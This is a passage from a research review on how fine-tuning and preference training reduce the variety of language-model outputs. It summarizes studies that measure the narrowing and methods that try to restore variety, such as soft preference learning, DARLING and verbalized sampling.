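Much of the variety in the RL-Zero models may have survived because training changed them so little, which weakens the result as a defence of reinforcement learning. Their training had no KL penalty to hold them near their starting point, but they still improved much less than the Think and Instruct models. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems, against 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the finished Think model. In comparisons scored by another language model, their stories beat the base model's only about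 half the time, whereas the Think and Instruct stories did so more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero also used rewards for things like correct mathematics and working code, so it does not show what RLHF would do if applied directly to a base model.

### Wording, content and mistakes

Across the 15 tasks, the effective number of modes fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. Wording often did not narrow in the same way. On story prompts, the Think line's score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and its effective number of modes fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A user who asked the finished Think model for several stories would probably get much the same kind of story each time, in different words.

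The rise in distinct phrases may overstate how inventive the wording became, because base models sometimes repeat themselves within a long text, which lowers their score. On GSM8K and one-sentence news summaries, however, the finished models' wording and content were both less varied than the base model's.

A third measure is whether answers to the same prompt contradict each other. A model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another scores the answers, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreements. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes many contested topics, the base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's answers thus still contradicted each other more than they agreed, although semantic diversity on this task had fallen by 78 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues could not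 tell whether the model was expressing different views or was inconsistent.

Variety can fall without any loss to the user, for example when a base model gets a sum wrong in nine different ways and training removes the wrong answers. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. They then measured how much of the drop remained among the correct answers.

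| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety came from removing programs that didn't work, while on IFEval only about a sixth came from removing failures. The exact shares are uncertain. For the finished models on MBPP, the average diversity scores that Karouzos and colleagues publish imply that a little over 60 per cent of the drop remains after failures are removed, not 38 per cent.

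Even narrowing among correct answers limits a common way to improve accuracy, which is to draw many answers and take the most frequent one. With 16 answers, this method raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56 to 80 per cent, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points. The Think model was already much more accurate, and its 16 answers were so alike that comparing them added little.

Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so this method can't separate errors from legitimate alternatives. Both finished lines kept 37 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity on stories and 22 per cent on PRISM. Some of the lost text was probably rambling or irrelevant, since the judging model strongly preferred the later versions. But users have most reason to want different answers on these tasks, and the losses were much larger than on precise instructions or geometry.

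### How much of this was human feedback

Very little of the Olmo 3 training that Karouzos and colleagues describe used human ratings. Other models generated the Think line's fine-tuning answers. Its DPO pairs came from delta learning, which typically pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and marks the stronger model's as preferred. The Instruct line added pairs judged by a GPT model. In the final stage, programs checked the answers. Karouzos and colleagues mention no comparisons by paid raters at any stage.

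A model can therefore lose about two thirds of its variety without anyone rating its outputs, so a chatbot being narrower than its base model is weaker evidence that raters narrowed it. Preference training as such is also harder to blame, at least in the Think line, where most of the loss came before it.

But the results don't rule out human feedback as a cause of narrowing. The Instruct line's drop at DPO shows that preference training can remove a lot of variety from a model that still has some, and the DPO loss works the same way whether a person or a program chose the preferred answer. Human ratings may also have had an indirect effect, because DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT models that wrote many of Olmo 3's training answers had gone through preference training themselves. If that training had narrowed their answers, Olmo 3 learned from answers that already lacked variety.

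The reward model for summaries in Kirk and colleagues' experiment learned from people's preferences, so the experiment tests the critics' claim more directly than the Olmo 3 study does. However, it does not show whether preferences from another source would have narrowed the model just as much. A direct test would train two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one on people's comparisons and the other on a model's comparisons of the same pairs.

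### Narrower than what?

All the Olmo 3 losses are relative to the base model, which isn't necessarily the right standard. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with human answers instead. Its measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(y)².

If people choose between two survey answers in proportions of 90 to 10, two random people give the same answer 82 per cent of the time. A model that splits 98 to 2 is too narrow, because two of its answers match 96 per cent of the time. If it splits 70 to 30, they match only 58 per cent of the time and the model is too varied, which is called over-dispersion. For longer answers, the paper measures average similarity instead of exact matches.

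*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports both too little and too much variety in four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large social surveys, three of the four models started with a median collision probability between 1.6 and 2.9 times that of the human respondents, meaning their answers were less varied than people's. On programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people did. Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved both the models that varied too little and those that varied too much towards the human level. On the surveys, all four ended close to it.

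The paper also proves a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be. If p is the distribution of human answers and q the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q).

If the KL divergence is 0.01, for example, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. Successful supervised fine-tuning lowers this divergence, so with enough data from a varied population, the model's variety must approach the population's.

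This result is compatible with the collapse of the Think line. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety in its examples. The survey answers came from thousands of people, while the Think line's answers came from two related models. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't inherently narrow a model, but developers often use narrow data. The finding doesn't carry over to RLHF, which trains a model to earn high reward rather than to match the proportions in a set of examples.

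### The same model without its chat format

Software wraps a user's request in a chat template before passing it to a finished chatbot. The template adds markers showing where the user's turn begins and where the assistant should reply. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without the template in five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, keeping the model and the instruction the same in each comparison.

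The plain instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On short stories from the ROCStories collection, removing the template doubled the semantic diversity of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, Yun and colleagues asked a model 1,024 times for a random news item. With the template, most of the headlines were about science. Without it, they also covered sport, health, politics and other subjects.

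Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones made only a modest difference to variety, so the exact markers were not the main cause of the loss. Even with just the plain words "user" and "assistant", answers varied less than with a bare instruction. With the template, the model's choice of tokens was also more predictable early in the answer, which suggests that the kind of reply was set almost at once.

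This effect can occur without preference training. One of the five models, a version of Tülu 3 with only supervised fine-tuning, also gave more varied answers without the template on eight of the nine tasks. A bare instruction may also make a model more likely to give off-task answers, which the semantic measure would count as variety. Still, much of the variety that seems lost in ordinary use may remain available under a different prompt.

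Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered. On most tasks, variety hardly changed while accuracy fell, by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry problems. They concluded that the collapse is in the model's weights and that changing the format doesn't reverse it. This appears to contradict the previous result, but their experiment kept the chat format. Their claim that variety never recovered is also too strong, because their own figures show a large rise on all three summarization tasks. For the finished model's summaries of Reddit posts, semantic diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Those summaries also became much worse, and the judging model preferred them to a reference summary only 12.5 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent.

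### Training towards one side of a disagreement

A loss of variety in a model's default answers matters less if users can get something else by asking. Steerability is how well a model takes on a view or style when told to. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model to favour one view also makes it worse at expressing the opposite view on request.

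The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions from a collection called CDEval. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism, or comfort with uncertainty versus a wish for structure. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each of the six values, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, making 12 copies in total. They kept about half of the questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

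They then tested three things:

1. The default: which action the model chooses when nobody tells it what view to take.
2. Steerability: whether it chooses the matching action when told to follow one view, and also when told to follow the other.
3. Recognition: whether it can identify which action matches a described view, for both views.

These are the averages for Llama 3.1 on the test questions, before and after supervised fine-tuning.

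| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Follows both views when told to | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognizes both views | 76% | 11% |

The 50 per cent in the first row follows from the design, since each question counts twice, once for a model trained towards each side. The change was almost as complete on work and family questions, which were not used in training. The models had apparently learned to favour a value in general and not just particular answers.

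The loss of steerability was smaller in free-text answers. Dierking and colleagues removed the two options, asked the models to reply in their own words and had another model rate the replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. When told to argue for the side that training had opposed, the original model scored 6.28 and the finished model 5.12. The finished model still leaned towards the requested side, although it almost never chose that side in the multiple-choice test. The near-total loss in that test was therefore partly a result of its format, which was also used in training.

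The researchers repeated the multiple-choice training with RLHF on Llama 3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. In RLHF, a weaker KL penalty (a lower β) generally shifted the default further, as the theory of collapse implies. The model favoured the trained side 52 per cent of the time at β = 0.2, 69 per cent at β = 0.05 and about 90 per cent at β = 0.02. Steerability on multiple-choice questions also fell faster with a weaker penalty, but in free text it depended more on the length of training. The RLHF figures are less reliable than those for supervised fine-tuning because, after RLHF, the models gave on average less than half of their probability to the two answer letters.

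DPO most clearly separated the shift in the default from the loss of steerability. At every penalty strength (β) tested, the default moved almost entirely to the trained side. Fewer than a quarter of the questions remained steerable at β = 0.05, but more than 80 per cent did at β = 2. A model can therefore have a strong default and still adopt the opposite view when asked, and a user who sees only the default can't tell whether it will.

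Dierking and colleagues decided which side should win and labelled the pairs to match, rather than collecting preferences from raters. In some of the RLHF runs, they simulated disagreement by giving the opposite label to 25 or 45 per cent of the training questions. With 25 per cent opposed, the reward model still scored the majority's side higher on most questions, including new ones, and at the weakest KL penalty the default shifted to 93 per cent, as far as it had with unanimous labels. With 45 per cent opposed, it reached 70 per cent. In the 25 per cent case, the minority labels had therefore lost nearly all their influence before the KL penalty applied, because the reward model had generalized the majority's preference to questions with the opposite label.

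When a model failed to follow the view opposed in training, it either didn't recognize the action that matched that view or recognized it and chose the other one anyway. Dierking and colleagues call the second case a refusal, although the model still picks an action rather than declining to answer. Most failures were of the first kind. When a model could no longer follow that view on a question, it usually failed the recognition test on that question too, and the two abilities declined at similar rates.

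"Recognition" may be too strong a word for what these models lost. Supervised fine-tuning had taught them to pick one side's action whenever they saw the two options. A model that does the same in the recognition test fails it, whatever it knows about the two views. The free-text results and the effect of brief further training on recognition questions, which brought both abilities back above 90 per cent, suggest that much of the knowledge remained. Dierking and colleagues don't claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability.

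In an additional test on real opinion surveys, they trained Llama 3.1 towards the majority position of one political group, either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, on questions where the two groups disagreed. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent, so a loss of recognition can't explain why the model became harder to steer on these questions.

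## Training experiments: attempts to keep variety

A remedy that restores variety is good evidence about what caused the loss only if it would have failed if the cause had been different. If changing one ingredient of training restores variety, that ingredient probably contributed to the loss. Raising the sampling temperature, however, can restore variety whatever the cause. For each token, the software raises the model's probabilities to the power 1/t and rescales them, so a temperature t above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely in any model.

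### Separating the two parts of the penalty

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for putting its entropy and cross-entropy terms under one weight. Their remedy, soft preference learning, gives each term its own weight. It maximizes

(average reward) + ω · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀).

The entropy H(π) rewards variety, and the cross-entropy H(π, π₀) penalizes drift from the starting model. With ω = β this is ordinary RLHF. In general the best policy is

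π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/ω) · exp(r(y)/ω).

At β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF makes the model almost certain to give the answer that won an 80 to 20 vote. If both answers start out equally likely, raising ω to 0.5 lowers that answer's share to 94 per cent, and raising ω to 1 lowers it to 80 per cent, matching the vote.

Slocum and colleagues tested soft preference learning by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's human comparisons, using a version of the objective that works like DPO. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality, and in all nine pairings soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia, and at a temperature of 1.4 one of its stories broke down into fragments of computer code. The model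 trained with soft preference learning wrote readable stories about a Dr. Alanna and a Dr. Emma Hughes, although the second contained a muddled reference to someone called Brenden.

Quality fell as ω rose further. In a separate experiment on mathematics, which used AI feedback, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The varied model was ahead only on hard problems with many attempts. On the hardest GSM8K problems, it beat DPO by 10 per cent when each had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's result with only 84.

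These experiments show that a training objective can keep more variety with moderate trade-offs. They are weaker evidence that the KL penalty caused the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues show algebraically that the new optimum is the ordinary DPO optimum raised to the power β/ω and rescaled. This acts as a temperature on whole answers instead of single tokens, so it would flatten a narrow distribution even if something other than the KL penalty had narrowed it.

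### Rewards that count variety

In ordinary RLHF, an answer's reward doesn't depend on what else the model would have written. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, a method that also rewards an answer for differing from the model's other answers. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the above-average ones more likely. DARLING multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, as judged by a trained classifier. If two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug", each of those two gets two thirds of its score, and the other two keep their full scores.

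The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. The table gives the number of distinct answers on a test called NoveltyBench and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judged quality.

| Further training | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
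| Quality × variety | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

This is a better test of cause because the starting model, prompts and reward model stayed the same, and the extra factor was nearly the only change. Training on quality alone removed about 60 per cent of the smaller model's distinct answers, but training with the same quality scores caused no comparable loss once repetition lowered the reward. How much a model narrows therefore depends on both the preferences stored in the reward model and whether the objective rewards variety.

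The gain in variety may look larger than it is, since the classifier learned from the same human annotations as the one in NoveltyBench, so training rewarded almost exactly what the test measured. Quality also rose on the benchmarks, which Li and colleagues attribute to wider exploration during training, but one of their examples suggests a drawback. A user who wanted a leather wallet asked for a single shop and said that the reasoning was unnecessary. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with a long justification.

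### Matching a whole distribution

Other researchers train the model to match a target distribution. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute the narrowing they see in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to the mode-seeking direction of the KL divergence. Their method, DMPO, gives each answer in a sampled group a target share of probability proportional to exp(r/temperature), where r is the answer's reward. It adds the average squared difference between these target shares and the model's own to the GRPO loss. On difficult optimization puzzles, such as finding short routes through many cities, DMPO's solutions scored 43.9 per cent on a measure of closeness to the optimum, compared with 40.1 per cent for GRPO's. On versions of the puzzles with pictures, the scores were 43.1 and 38.4 per cent.

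These scores measure quality, so they support the claim about variety only indirectly. They also can't confirm the diagnosis, because reversing the order of the two distributions doesn't change the squared difference between them.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces the problem to the use of average reward, which gives common outcomes more weight simply because they are common. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its frequency in the group. Suppose six of eight goldfish poems rhyme and all eight earn a reward of 1. Ordinarily, the rhymed poems together have three times the weight of the unrhymed ones. After the correction, each rhymed poem counts for 1.33 and each unrhymed poem for 4, so the two kinds have equal weight. In theory, training then settles where each outcome's share is proportional to its reward.

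The researchers tested this on a small two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. GRPO ended up in one region, while the corrected version covered all four. Both had an entropy bonus, so a lack of encouragement to explore doesn't explain the difference, and the correction changes exactly what the theory identifies as the cause. The evidence is still modest. The correction reduced the distance from the target distribution by about 90 per cent on this grid, but only by about 30 per cent on a four-dimensional one. Proportional shares also inherently lower quality, since an answer half as good as the best one appears half as often.

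### Deciding how often each view appears

A developer might want two sides of a contested question to appear equally often, whatever the reward model prefers. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for this to the RLHF objective. The developer specifies a target q, the share that each view should have, and the objective loses w · KL(p ‖ q), where p is the actual share of each view in the model's answers and w is the weight of the new penalty. At the optimum,

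p(view) ∝ p_RLHF(view)^(β/(β+w)) · q(view)^(w/(β+w)),

with p_RLHF for the shares that ordinary RLHF would produce. If those are 99 to 1, the target is 50 to 50 and β = 0.1, the model ends at 91 to 9 when w = 0.1 and at 61 to 39 when w = 0.9. Within each view, the relative probabilities of different answers stay as RLHF would have set them. A model could therefore give both sides equal time and still argue each side in one stock way.

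The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to pick out the prompts the target applies to and another to place each answer on a scale between the two views. It then pools the ratings over all relevant prompts, because estimating the shares for each prompt would take many more samples. With pooling, a model could meet a 50 to 50 target without ever varying its answer to the same question, for example by always recommending detailed trip planning and always recommending flexible working hours. Dierking and colleagues argue that proportions across many prompts are what matters in deployment, which is reasonable for a population of users but less so for one person who keeps asking about the same decision.

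In a preliminary test, they rewarded a Llama 3 8B model for favouring one side of one cultural value and set a target distribution for another. In both settings they tried, the model moved to the rewarded side on the first value and closer to the target on the second. They did not test the harder case, in which the reward and the target conflict on the same value.

Their other remedy, brief further training on recognition questions, restores the user's ability to override the default. It brought the Llama 3.1 models' steerability back above 90 per cent but left their one-sided defaults largely intact. A narrow default and a loss of steerability can thus have separate remedies. However, the recognition questions and the steering instructions are worded similarly, so some of the improvement may have carried over directly from the questions to the instructions.

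### Asking for several answers at once

All of these methods require access to the training process, whereas verbalized sampling requires only a different prompt, such as a request for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke therefore produces a stock joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes produces a spread similar to the one in the base model's training data. When asked for US states in this way, Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, whereas direct requests kept producing a few states such as California and Texas.

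Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of direct requests. People also rated how different the two texts in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

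For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list, but for stories a plain list hardly helped. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that, on simple questions with many valid answers, Zhang and colleagues' original prompt did worse than a plain request for all the answers. When GPT-4o generated up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent and the original prompt 77.6 per cent. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 per cent.

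The stated probabilities can also be unreliable. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini's stated probabilities were overconfident and less accurate than the frequencies in repeated samples, although GPT-5.4-nano's were better calibrated than the frequencies. The standard prompt lowered writing quality somewhat, but less in larger models. A version that has the model reason first avoided this drop in the larger models and improved their writing.

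Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 experiments that lost variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but Zhang and colleagues appear to have addressed it that way. They measured the semantic diversity of poems written by Tülu 3 70B at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4 per cent.

| Stage | Direct request | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% | about 30% |
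| After DPO | 10.8% | about 30% |

After DPO, a direct request kept 24 per cent of the base model's variety and verbalized sampling 67 per cent.

The two studies mostly tested different changes. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning but still requested one answer at a time, and the spread of answers stayed narrow. Zhang and colleagues changed the request itself. The same weights produce a separate distribution of answers for each prompt, so a model can be repetitive when a user asks for one poem and varied when the user asks for five. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found a similar gap in simulations of human behaviour, where general-purpose models tended to describe a population's spread of responses more accurately than they reproduced it through repeated sampling.

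Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too broad if it covers every prompt, but verbalized sampling still left a third of the base model's variety missing, and the score may overstate the recovery. Zhang and colleagues generated 30 poems per prompt in six lists of five. If a model returned the same five poems in every list, 83 per cent of the pairs would still be two different poems. A high score shows that the model has at least a handful of alternatives, which is much less than the range of a base model. Running the same prompts on the Olmo 3 checkpoints would show how much variety these prompts can recover after a collapse that happened mainly in fine-tuning.

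The remedy's success also does not confirm that raters' typicality bias caused the narrowing, because the remedy already helped Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The table suggests that DPO halved the variety of this model's direct answers but barely changed what the other prompt could elicit. This fits the view that preference training made many poems unlikely without removing the model's ability to write them.

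Newer methods train models to vary on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with special tokens that each select a kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the collection of contested prompts of the same name, also trains a control for variety into the model, so that later reinforcement learning can draw on more than one kind of correct solution.

### Who sets the proportions

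Each method favours some distribution of answers, even if nobody chose it. In Slocum and colleagues' invented survey on income inequality, 10 per cent of raters favoured tax cuts for the wealthy. If the starting model is equally likely to recommend each of the four proposals, a model trained with soft preference learning at ω = 1 recommends tax cuts 10 per cent of the time. DARLING gives less reward to common kinds of answer, which pushes equally good kinds towards equal shares, so tax cuts would rise towards 25 per cent. With verbalized sampling, their share would roughly reflect how often they appear in the training text. With stance-distribution matching, it would be whatever share the developer entered.

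All four results are more varied than ordinary RLHF's, which at β = 0.1 would recommend a higher minimum wage almost every time. But each gives influence to different people: the raters a company recruits, the annotators who decided which answers count as different, the people who wrote the text on the web, or the developer.

Someone also has to decide which questions should get several answers. An even split makes sense for travel plans but would be absurd for whether vaccines cause autism. In stance-distribution matching, the developer chooses which disagreements should have a target distribution, and a language model identifies the prompts that fall under them. Dierking and colleagues treat choosing principles as a normative problem, separate from the technical problem of making a model follow them, and leave open how developers should choose the targets.

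## Measurements on released text and image models

Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it the same question fifty times and compare the answers. Researchers have done this with far more models than they could afford to train, including commercial ones. This method can show how varied a model's answers are but not why, because released models differ in their training data, their filters and the hidden instructions that providers add to each request, as well as in human feedback. Comparing a tuned model with its own base model removes only the differences in base training.

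### Similar answers within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a short description of a range of iPhone cases. They drew 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models and calculated the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each model's answers to the same request. This average was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

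Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen produced identical sentences. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but list training data, alignment, memorization and contamination with other models' outputs as possibilities. Several of these would make models similar even without human feedback.

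In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated part of the study with 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked for metaphors about 12 topics and found that responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. On this measure, the newer models were about as repetitive as those in the original study. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compares models released since 2023 and reports that they are becoming less creative on open-ended tasks.

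However, Schaeffer and colleagues dispute what a similarity of 0.8 means. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and a tone, so they score high even if their ideas differ. The researchers measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median was between 0.70 and 0.72, depending on how they separated the ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of answers from one model in the original study, 61 per cent exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The answers therefore do converge somewhat, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

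Another of Jiang and colleagues' measures has the same problem. They pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 varied human writers.

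The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The models' answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model note what each answer compared time to. Among 2,150 answers from the original study, 90 per cent used a river, 3 per cent used weaving, and the rest were spread across many rarer comparisons. The answers were therefore more concentrated on one idea than the original description implied.

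People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might favour the river too. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to compare with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but discarded them, suspecting that language models had written most of the answers.

They also tested whether rewording the prompt helps. When they told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose, the most common idea's share of the answers the labelling model could classify fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

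Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores matched the average human ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. Such mismatches matter because a small β magnifies differences in reward. But the weaker match does not show that reward models are unusually bad at near-ties, because correlations nearly always fall when researchers keep only answers of similar quality, where small errors matter more.

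### Counting answers that are worth reading

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical definition of variety. Two answers count as different if someone who has read one would benefit from reading the other, so a story with new character names but the same plot doesn't count as new. A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pairs makes this judgement. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79 per cent in one place and 71 per cent in another.

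The researchers drew ten answers from each of 20 tuned models for 1,100 prompts. They also calculated a utility score out of 10 that combines quality with novelty. A repeated answer adds nothing to the score, and later answers count for less because users may stop reading.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
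| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

For a human comparison, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts. All eight were from the same institution, so their answers probably varied less than the general public's would, but they still varied more than those of most models. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the researchers named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its answers printed in the paper.

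Eight people are a demanding standard for one model because, as Zhang, Diddee and colleagues point out, a single person would probably name the same car every time. They also found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the human group when asked for a different answer with their earlier answers in view. The models could produce the alternatives but rarely did so without being asked.

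*NoveltyBench* includes no base models, so it can't show how much tuning reduced variety, but its results suggest that human feedback isn't the only influence on variety. Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter version gave almost twice as many different answers as its 27-billion-parameter version, although models in one family usually go through similar post-training. However, larger models may learn the same preferences more thoroughly, so the effects of size and feedback are hard to separate.

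### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared tuned models with their base models. The base models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tuned models were Meta's instruction-tuned versions and three Tülu 3 checkpoints, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the full training recipe.

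When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models came fairly close to an even spread. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing tendency. People asked for a random number tend to choose 7 too.

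When writing ten numbers in a row, however, all three 70B Tülu models used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did, mostly because they avoided repeats. Ten truly random numbers from this range most often include three repeats, as did the base models' lists. The tuned models' lists most often had none, so they looked more random but were easier to predict.

Predictability is a disadvantage in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a game of hide-and-seek against a program that had access to the probabilities of the model's next move and chose the best reply. The table gives the 70B models' percentage of wins minus losses.

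| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu, fine-tuning only | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu, after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu, whole recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Llama Instruct | −50 | −38 |

Since the three Tülu models are successive stages of one recipe, comparing their scores gives some evidence of which stages caused the loss. In hide-and-seek, supervised fine-tuning accounts for a little over half of the total loss and DPO for most of the rest. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO accounts for more of the loss. The 8B models' scores fell in the same order.

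For the last test, West and Potts took five four-line poems on each of four topics, including coffee and sleep, from each of the 70B base model, Llama Instruct and the finished Tülu model. Online participants compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate sets of comparisons. A base-model poem won every contest for originality and none for pleasantness. One of the base model's poems about coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while a Tülu poem about coffee describes a rich aroma filling the morning air.

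People's overall preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This fits the idea that ratings reward agreeable, familiar writing, but the evidence is weak because there were only four topics. The base model's poems had the worst median rank for overall preference, although one of them won a contest. Originality is also a property of a single poem, so a model could write strange poems that all resemble each other.

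### Do simulated people differ from each other?

Some researchers hope to use language models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments. To replace people, the models would have to reproduce the differences between them as well as a wide range of answers. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested this in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* with 150 simulated people and 199 words, asking each simulated person twice which colour went with a word.

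In earlier experiments with people, a person's two answers were usually closer to each other than to other people's answers. A model that draws every answer at random from one wide range of colours would not show this pattern. On a measure of how much variation within individuals differs from variation between them, people scored 15.8 and every model scored far lower. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 lower on average than their counterparts without that training, much less than the gap between models and people.

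The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, along with similar comparisons between American politicians. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of a given animal or politician. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored lower, and preference tuning was associated with a further drop of about 0.08. The models also generally did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

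Raising the temperature did little to make the simulated people more varied. Changing the text before the question helped more, but invented biographies helped less than unrelated or scrambled text. The variation such prompts add is therefore hard to interpret as differences between people.

Murthy and colleagues conclude that alignment to human or synthetic preferences reduces conceptual diversity, but their evidence for human preferences is weak. Four of the five preference-tuned models were trained on AI feedback. The exception was Llama 2 Chat, but the researchers excluded its base model from both analyses because it gave too many invalid answers. This leaves only a comparison between models with and without AI feedback.

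### When tuned models are more varied

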